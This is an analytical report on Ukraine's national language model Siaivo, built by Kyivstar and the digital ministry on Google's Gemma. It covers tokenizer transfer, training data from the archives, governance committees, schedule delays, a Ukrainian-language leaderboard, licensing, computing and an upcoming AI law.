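A language model stores a learned list of numbers for each token, and a new token has none. *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl, 2025) describes the solution used for Lapa. The original 12-billion-parameter Gemma averaged 78% on two tests of reading and knowledge in Ukrainian. Filling in the missing numbers by averaging those of similar tokens gave 54% at best. The paper's own method uses the original model as a teacher and adjusts the new tokens' numbers until each word influences the rest of the sentence much as it did before. After seven hours of this training, the average was back to 77%.

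On one test of translating long texts from English into Ukrainian, the score did not recover and was 8.7, down from 14.4, while translation in the other direction improved slightly. Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl expected ordinary further training to close the remaining gaps, so Lapa's claim to have changed the tokenizer "without loss of model quality" is probably true only of the finished model.

Kyivstar and the ministry also plan to improve Gemma's tokenizer, but they have not published any figures for Siaivo. They could reuse Lapa's Ukrainian tokens, which are public. *Writing-System-Level Tokenizer Adaptation for Byte-Level BPE* (2026) has already used them to adapt the tokenizers of models from Nvidia and OpenAI. The new tokens have to replace existing ones, and the team would need to choose carefully which ones to replace because Siaivo is also meant to serve speakers of Russian and Crimean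 Tatar.

### Where the text comes from

At the time of the Gemma announcement, the partners were collecting material from more than 90 state institutions. Reuters lists court registries, educational publishers, regional archives and records of Russia's actions during the war. By April 2026, more than 50 partners, including media, universities and libraries, had handed over material, according to dev.ua's *The Ukrainian State Archives transferred 10 terabytes of data*. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first includes institutions that had yet to deliver and the second includes private organisations.

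In its January 2026 announcement, *Be part of the history of Ukrainian artificial intelligence* (2026), the ministry had asked for more text: news, interviews, textbooks, dissertations, fiction, literary criticism, digitised archives, technical manuals and product reviews.

The largest contribution the ministry has reported is 10 terabytes from the State Archives, which it equates with 70,000 books, or about 143 megabytes per book. The plain text of a 300-page Ukrainian book takes only about 1 megabyte, so nearly all of the 10 terabytes must be page images of roughly half a megabyte each. The text in them would come to about 70 gigabytes, less than the 113 gigabytes of the existing open collection Malyuk. That is very roughly 10 billion tokens, under a third of what Lapa's team added to Gemma. razomua.media's *70,000 Books from Archives and Zero Budget Hryvnias* calls the donation nearly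 five times the size of English Wikipedia, which it puts at 21 gigabytes. The full 10 terabytes would actually be nearly 500 times that size, and the text alone a little over three times.

The donation is therefore valuable mainly because much of it has never been online. It is also hard to use because the archives are partly handwritten and in several languages. Ivasechko and Lipianina-Honcharenko's *Semi-automatic pipeline for constructing HTR corpora from Ukrainian-language historical documents* lists non-standard spelling and varied handwriting as further obstacles to machine reading. The model learns any errors the software makes when reading a page.

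On 9 November 2026 the news site Internetua reported a call for volunteers to correct such errors. Volunteers use a web tool called Label Studio to compare the machine-read text with the scan, fix mistakes, add missing lines, separate table cells that the software has run together and mark handwritten passages. They need no technical experience, and the project team makes the final check. Volunteers could not check everything, because 70,000 books of 300 pages would contain 21 million pages, which would take 1.75 million hours at five minutes a page. Their corrections are probably more useful as examples for improving the recognition software. Public access is promised for January 2027, so much of this text may reach only a later version of the model.

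### Rights, personal data and other languages

The ministry promises contributors "transparent legal terms" under which their texts will serve "exclusively to strengthen Ukrainian AI". It will also name them in a final report. The promise of exclusive use is difficult to keep if the partners release Siaivo as planned, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use it for other purposes, in any country. A publisher that changes its mind would have little recourse, since developers cannot simply delete one book from a trained model. In its announcement, the ministry does not explain whether authors have to agree as well as the publishers and newspapers that supply their work.

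Court records and accounts of the war also contain sensitive details about victims, witnesses and defendants. Language models sometimes memorise passages and repeat them, so someone has to remove names and other identifying details before training. Total Telecom reports that the partners have said sensitive national data will stay in Ukraine, but the first training was to take place on Google's computers abroad. Both can be true only if the team keeps sensitive records out of the training text.

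The model has to cope with more than standard Ukrainian. Borniakov gave Reuters the example of his hometown, Bolhrad in the Odesa region, where people mix Ukrainian, Russian and Bulgarian in a way that existing models handle badly. The partners also want it to handle Russian, which many Ukrainians speak, and Crimean Tatar. Gemma has seen plenty of Russian, so the challenge there is to keep the language and discard the propaganda. For Crimean Tatar the problem is a lack of text. The study that reused Lapa's tokens tested them on 100,000 Ukrainian documents but could find only 94 in Crimean Tatar written in Cyrillic. (Crimean Tatar also has a Latin alphabet.)

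### Who decides what the model should say

Four expert committees with more than 70 members set the standards for the model. In August 2025, dev.ua's *Who will shape the brain of Ukrainian AI* introduced their leaders. Oleksii Molchanovskyi of the Ukrainian Catholic University leads on technology, including training, testing and security. Olena Andriienko, a lawyer at the advertising group Publicis, leads on ethics and law. Yuliia Chernobrov, who heads the National Commission on State Language Standards, leads on language. Oleksandr Alfiorov, a historian whom the government appointed head of the Ukrainian Institute of National Remembrance in June 2025, leads on culture and history.

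The ministry recruited the other experts through an open call. In *Looking for data and experts to develop the Ukrainian Large Language Model* (2025), it asked for specialised education, publications or large projects, and an "excellent reputation". It sought human rights defenders and dialect specialists as well as engineers. Some were to work in Kyivstar's project office, inside the company whose model the committees oversee.

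The committees draw up standards, monitor compliance and set the project's overall vision together with the ministry and Kyivstar. Reuters calls them "advisory" but says they have "binding authority". The public descriptions do not explain what happens if Kyivstar or the ministry disagrees with a committee. The public has voted only on the name. In March 2026, 136,090 people chose among ten finalists in the Diia app, and Siaivo ("radiance") won with 22,601 votes, or 17%.

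Lapa's team built a judgement about history into the model. They took claims that fact-checkers had labelled as Russian propaganda, along with rebuttals, and used other models to generate many similar pairs. They trained a program on these examples to score how truthful a text was, removed the texts it flagged from the training data, and trained Lapa to answer the false claims with facts. This works well for a claim such as that Crimea belongs to Russia. But if the same filter were applied to the State Archives, it might remove many Soviet documents, which are full of propaganda but are also evidence of how the Soviet state worked.

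The greater danger is that a committee treats a disputed question as settled. The UPA, Ukraine's wartime insurgent army, killed Polish civilians in Volhynia. Poland's parliament has called the killings genocide, and Ukraine rejects the term. An honest answer would describe the killings and explain the disagreement. But Alfiorov, who is responsible for history in the model, also runs the state body for national memory, and if Siaivo replaces Gemini in Diia, people will get its answers through an official service. Historians do have good reasons to check a model that Russia will try to discredit, and Alfiorov's brief includes reducing cultural bias. Outsiders could judge the result better if they could see the committees' standards and the examples behind them. Lapa's team published its datasets so that other researchers could check them, whereas the ministry has promised a list of contributing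 institutions and people.

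## The pilot model, the missed dates and the question of control in 2026

The four committees got their first model to judge in June 2026. Kyivstar told DOU that an experimental version of Siaivo had entered closed testing, according to dev.ua's *The Ukrainian language model "Syayvo" has begun to be tested*. This version had 4 billion parameters and was mainly meant to prepare the team for a larger model.

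### A rehearsal with a small model

Andrii Zhelieznyak, who leads the introduction of analytics at Kyivstar, told Ekonomichna Pravda that the work has two stages. In the first, the team prepares the data, sets up its working methods and trains the small pilot model. In the second, it trains the large model, which the public will use. The pilot lets engineers practise training, testing and adjusting a model while mistakes waste less computation. The computation needed to train a conventional model grows roughly in proportion to its number of parameters, so a model with 30 billion would need seven or eight times as much as the pilot to train on the same text.

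The ministry's early plan also included a medium-sized model. The team has dropped it and will go straight to the large one, according to the news site Ukrainian Wall. This saves time, but the pilot can't reveal problems that appear only at larger sizes, such as unstable training or work that is hard to divide among many processors.

The team learned to use unfamiliar equipment during the pilot. Kyivstar had first estimated its computing needs in Nvidia processors, but Siaivo is trained on TPUs, which are processors Google designs for its own data centres. TPUs need different software, so the engineers had to rebuild part of the training process.

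### The closed test

By June 2026 the engineers had finished continued pre-training and supervised fine-tuning and were adjusting the model's answers. The committees were looking for its strengths and weaknesses in language, history, technology, and ethics and law. Kyivstar's announcement is evidence that the team can run the training process from start to finish, but it contains no scores or sample answers, so it doesn't show how well the model writes Ukrainian. The most useful result would be a comparison with the unadapted Gemma of the same size, like the one Babarytskyi and colleagues made for MamayLM.

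An RBC-Ukraine article that Internetua republished on 10 August 2026 dates the test to June 2025 and says the prototype passed it. The year must be a mistake, because Kyivstar signed the memorandum only on 17 June 2025 and the partners announced their choice of Gemma that December. Glavcom, a Ukrainian news site, reported the closed test as news on 17 June 2026.

The August article also reports that testers check the model's language, its knowledge of Ukrainian culture and history, and whether it resists disinformation and avoids bias and invented facts. Automatic tests then compare it with other models.

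### Four schedules

The ministry and Kyivstar have changed the date three times. The first delay came from legal and technical problems the ministry had in collecting the training text, as dev.ua reported. On 7 January 2026 Fedorov promised a beta test in the spring, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Beta testing of national LLM planned for spring 2026* (2026). He expected the first text database to be ready in January, so the training text was due after the model itself should have been finished.

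| Announced | Promise | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | First version by December 2025 | Ekonomichna Pravda |
| January 2026 | Beta test in spring 2026 | Interfax-Ukraine |
| March 2026 | Beta release in late spring | WINWIN AI Center of Excellence |
| June 2026 | Large model finished by mid-November | Ekonomichna Pravda |
| August 2026 | Test version by the end of December, public access in January 2027 | Ekonomichna Pravda |

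Ukrainian Wall gives more detail on the causes. Much of the material was under copyright or existed only on paper, so the team had to build a system for removing personal details, cleaning the text and checking rights. Few people in Ukraine had trained a large language model, so Kyivstar hired engineers from neighbouring fields, taught them the work and brought in outside consultants, which took months.

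These explanations are plausible. INSAIT and the Lapa volunteers both released adapted models in 2025, so the method was not the obstacle. Both groups had more experience and trained mostly on text from the web, while Siaivo's partners wanted material that nobody had used before and were still assembling a team. But the partners could have foreseen both difficulties in June 2025, when they promised a model within six months.

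The move to a newer base model explains less of the delay. Google released Gemma 4 in early April 2026, months after the first missed date. The team was still working on the small model in June, so it would have missed the spring date for the large one anyway. When the ministry announced the name in late March, Koval promised an open test by the end of spring. Either the ministry meant to let the public try the pilot, or the promise was already unrealistic.

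Ferchuk told Ekonomichna Pravda in *Мінцифри відкриє доступ до мовної моделі Сяйво у січні 2027* that she had set the current schedule in August after meeting everyone involved in the launch. Minfin's *Україна готує власний аналог ChatGPT* (2026) repeated both dates on 16 October. In November the developers were still looking for volunteers to check scanned texts, according to Internetua. In early December the January date was unchanged, and the partners had not announced that the large model was ready.

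Even if they keep to it, people will get what Ferchuk called the "first test version" about 19 months after the signing. In 2025, Fedorov spoke of a year of beta testing. If that still applies, the finished model would arrive around the beginning of 2028.

### Gemma 3 or Gemma 4

Reports disagree about which version of Gemma the project uses, mostly because they cover different stages. In June 2026, dev.ua and Glavcom named Gemma 3 in reports about the pilot, which uses that version. Ekonomichna Pravda wrote that the developers would build the model on Gemma 4, a plan that concerns the large model. RBC-Ukraine's August article describes the whole project as based on Gemma 3, probably repeating the December 2025 announcement.

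Lytvyn (2026), in *Google випустила Gemma 4*, writes that the new family is based on Google's Gemini 3 and uses a mixture-of-experts design. Such a model contains many specialised parts and uses only a few of them for each token. One version, 26B-A4B, has 26 billion parameters but uses about 4 billion at a time. It therefore runs almost as fast as a small model, although the computer still has to hold all 26 billion in memory.

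The partners have not said which version they will adapt. The pilot will have prepared them less well for a mixture-of-experts version, because the team would also have to make sure the new Ukrainian text reaches the right parts of the network.

Changing the base model also means repeating work on the tokenizer, according to Ukrainian Wall. The team can probably keep its list of Ukrainian tokens, but Gemma 4 has to learn its own numerical representations of them.

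### Siaivo and Diia

Two accounts of Siaivo's future appeared within a day of each other in August 2026, and both drew on interviews with Ferchuk. RBC-Ukraine said Siaivo would become the basis for Diia.AI, for an educational assistant in the school app Mriia and for tools that analyse legislation. When Ekonomichna Pravda asked whether the model would appear in the Diia app or have its own interface, Ferchuk replied, "I don't think it will be connected with Diia."

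She was answering a question about the launch, while RBC-Ukraine described services that might follow once the state had received the model. These accounts most likely mean that Siaivo will open separately in January 2027 and may replace Gemini in Diia.AI later, but the ministry has set no date for the replacement. Waiting would make sense because Diia.AI has to reliably identify the right service for millions of people, and an untested model could do less damage helping lawyers search legislation.

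Officials have described a broad range of uses for the model from the beginning. Ukrinform's *Ukrainians choose 'Siaivo' as name for national AI language model* lists public services, business, education and defence. The OECD policy database's *National Large Language Model* (2026) adds the government's internal work. According to StratNews Global's *Ukraine Develops National AI Model on Google's Gemma Framework*, government services and Kyivstar's own platforms were to get the model first, followed by other companies.

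Stepan Mytish, head of the Ukrainian branch of the software company EPAM, told DOU in 2025 that he did not think a national model would affect his business or the industry, dev.ua reported. He saw such a model as part of an international trend and thought the state should give absolute priority to defence and AI.

### The ministry's leaderboard

In August 2026 the ministry opened the Ukrainian LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of how well models work in Ukrainian and a good way to test the case for Siaivo. It worked with the Ukrainian Catholic University and lang-uk, a community that develops language technology. Yurii Paniv, who leads Lapa, and Dmytro Chaplynskyi wrote the rules. International rankings had mostly tested models in English or used machine-translated questions, which can hide errors specific to Ukrainian.

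Internetua lists four groups of tests:

- translation of single sentences and whole paragraphs
- questions about a given text
- knowledge and reasoning, including questions from Ukraine's university entrance examination
- following complicated instructions

The leaderboard ranks models by their average place across its tests, which does not show how far apart they are. The first leaders included Gemma 4 26B-A4B, the 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of MamayLM, and Lapa. Gemma did especially well at following instructions and solving logical problems, and Lapa at translation. Lapa's team had used the same tests while training its model, which may have helped its score. The ministry published the code, data and results on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, so others can check them.

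Gemma 4's ranking matters most for Siaivo because the model matched others that had received extra training in Ukrainian, although nobody in Ukraine had adapted it. Google's new generation of models therefore already had much of the improvement that adaptation had added to the old one. This weakens the argument that Ukraine needs its own model because foreign ones handle Ukrainian badly.

The comparison somewhat favors Gemma 4, though. It ran in a reasoning mode, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. This improves the answer but uses more tokens and takes longer. MamayLM and Lapa started from the older Gemma 3, and two of the leading versions have less than half as many parameters as Gemma 4. Further training evidently still helps, and an adapted Gemma 4 could beat all of them.

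The tests also do not measure how a model handles Russian propaganda or what it costs to process Ukrainian text, although these are among the strongest reasons for adapting a model. The team plans to add cost, ethics and image tests, and later to add tasks involving administrative procedures, regulations and personal data, according to Delo.ua. Siaivo's developers should compare it with the unadapted Gemma 4 on all of these. If Siaivo does no better, the state could run Google's model on its own servers instead.

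Roman Kyslyi, the head of the ministry's AI Center, had discussed this possibility two months before the leaderboard opened. He told 24 Kanal that small open models such as Gemma 4 already give decent answers "out of the box" and would answer with the right context if someone connected them to the right sources. For that reason, one of his priorities is publishing more open data. He conceded that Ukrainian products could hardly match the quality of the largest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but he considered keeping data in Ukraine more important.

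Kyslyi's position supports the work around the model more strongly than a separate model. Diia.AI's retrieval from official documents would also work with Gemma 4, which can run in Ukraine. His better argument for training is that each good Ukrainian dataset improves the models trained on it and reduces the share of Russian propaganda in their training text. But this benefit comes from publishing the data, and would also reach Ukrainians through foreign models.

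### What Google's licence allows

Ukraine's independence depends first on what it may do with Gemma. Google published Gemma 3 under its own terms of use, which allow others to alter the model, build paid services on it and pass it on. Anyone who passes it on must bind the recipients to Google's list of prohibited uses. Google also reserves the right to restrict uses that it reasonably believes break the terms.

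The list does not ban military use in general, but it prohibits facilitating violence and tracking people without their consent, which could restrict the battlefield software that Borniakov described to Reuters. Ukraine could argue that these clauses do not cover lawful defence. The list also prohibits automated decisions that affect people's rights in areas such as social welfare, which could affect benefits in Diia. Google could not easily switch off a copy running on a closed Ukrainian network, but the state would be building important systems on terms that a foreign company interprets.

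Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. The licence allows military use, and Google cannot withdraw it from users who meet its few conditions, such as preserving copyright notices. Moving to Gemma 4 therefore removes one of the main legal weaknesses of the original plan, which may matter more than the improvement in quality. Google can still choose different terms for future versions or stop publishing open models.

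### Computers in Ukraine and abroad

Training still depends on Google. The partners planned to start on Google's computers abroad and move the finished model to Ukrainian data centres. Once they have the weights, they can run the model without Google's cloud. But training each new version takes a lot of computing power, and the team has built its methods around Google's TPUs. If the team lost access to them, it would have to rewrite part of the process for other processors.

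The state's own computing project, the AI Factory, uses Nvidia equipment. razomua.media's *Kyivstar and the Ministry of Digital Transformation to launch national LLM* describes the project as infrastructure for training and running AI. According to Ukrainian Wall, the state has bought some of the equipment and hopes to expand to dozens of computing clusters.

Running one copy of Siaivo should not be difficult. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 26 billion parameters takes up 52 gigabytes, which fits on a single high-end Nvidia processor. But serving millions of people takes many such processors and a steady supply of electricity. Russian strikes make both harder to guarantee, and Kyivstar has installed more than 3,500 backup generators to keep its network running. An open-weight model helps because the state can keep copies in several places, including abroad.

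Kyivstar may also supply the buildings. In June 2026 it signed a memorandum with the Ministry of Economy to explore a "sovereign, AI-ready data centre", with financial support from VEON, according to Telecompaper's *Kyivstar signs MoU with Ukraine govt to work on AI infrastructure*. In August, Delo.ua reported that the company was still considering how it might invest.

In September the AI company MeetKai announced that it would bring its platform and locally trained models to six countries on Nvidia equipment. Telecompaper's *MeetKai takes sovereign AI built on Nvidia to Veon markets* says MeetKai will work with VEON's operators in five of them, beginning with Kyivstar. The summary does not mention Siaivo. MeetKai might provide software for running Siaivo, or Kyivstar might offer businesses MeetKai's models instead. In the second case, Kyivstar would have less commercial reason to improve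 the national model it is building.

In all of these plans, "sovereign" describes equipment that Ukraine buys from an American manufacturer. Owning the machines still gives the state more control than renting them, because the processors it already has would keep working if the supplier stopped selling new ones.

### Ownership and upkeep

According to Digital State UA's *Ukraine Moves Toward a Sovereign AI Model*, the project uses no public money "at this stage", which leaves room for public spending later. Google keeps its copyright in the original Gemma weights whatever Kyivstar transfers to the state, so the state can own at most what the partners add. Under the Apache 2.0 licence, this should make little practical difference.

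The partners also promise to publish the basic version of Siaivo, the Ukrainian datasets and the software for training it further, Internetua reported. An open release would protect the state if Kyivstar lost interest, because another team could continue the work. But the datasets contain the contributors' own texts, so the partners will probably have to leave out copyrighted and sensitive material. Russia will also be able to download the model and search privately for questions that produce embarrassing answers.

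Siaivo's upkeep is the least settled question. Google released Gemma 4 four months after the partners announced they had chosen Gemma 3, and Siaivo will need a new base again to keep up. The cleaned texts, tests and experience would carry over, so the next version should take less effort than the first. But the engineers work for Kyivstar, and neither partner has publicly committed to paying them after the transfer. Without such a commitment, the state could own the model and have the legal right to change it, but lack the staff to do so.

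### New leaders and a planned AI law

Most of the people who made the original promises have left their posts. Fedorov moved to the defence ministry in January 2026, Borniakov then became acting digital minister, and Ferchuk had taken over by August. Danylo Tsvok was still chief AI officer in late January, according to the ministry's *AI agents, WIN-WIN partnerships and a homegrown LLM* (2026), and Kyslyi had succeeded him by June. Kyslyi has a doctorate in technical sciences, worked at Deloitte and Visa, and helps organise UNLP, a conference on Ukrainian language technology.

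The changes probably did not cause the first delay, since the December date passed while Fedorov was still minister. They may have made the schedule more realistic. Kyslyi knows the field from working in it, and Ferchuk set her dates only after consulting the people doing the work.

The ministry is also preparing an AI law. Its working group first met in June 2026. Glavcom writes both that the ministry plans to adopt the law by the end of the year and that the group will develop it during the year. Developing the law this year is the more realistic goal, because only parliament can pass it. Until now the ministry has relied on recommendations, voluntary commitments and a sandbox where companies test AI products under expert supervision. The sandbox received 90 applications in a year, and 15 products completed the checks.

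The law is supposed to align Ukraine with the European Union's AI Act. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that adapts someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes responsible as its provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Lapa's extra training added less than 1% to the text Gemma had learned from, and Siaivo is likely to stay well below a third too. If Ukraine copies this rule, the law may place few duties on Kyivstar for the model itself. The rules for services that help decide who receives a benefit would then matter more, and they would apply to the state whether it used Siaivo or Gemini.
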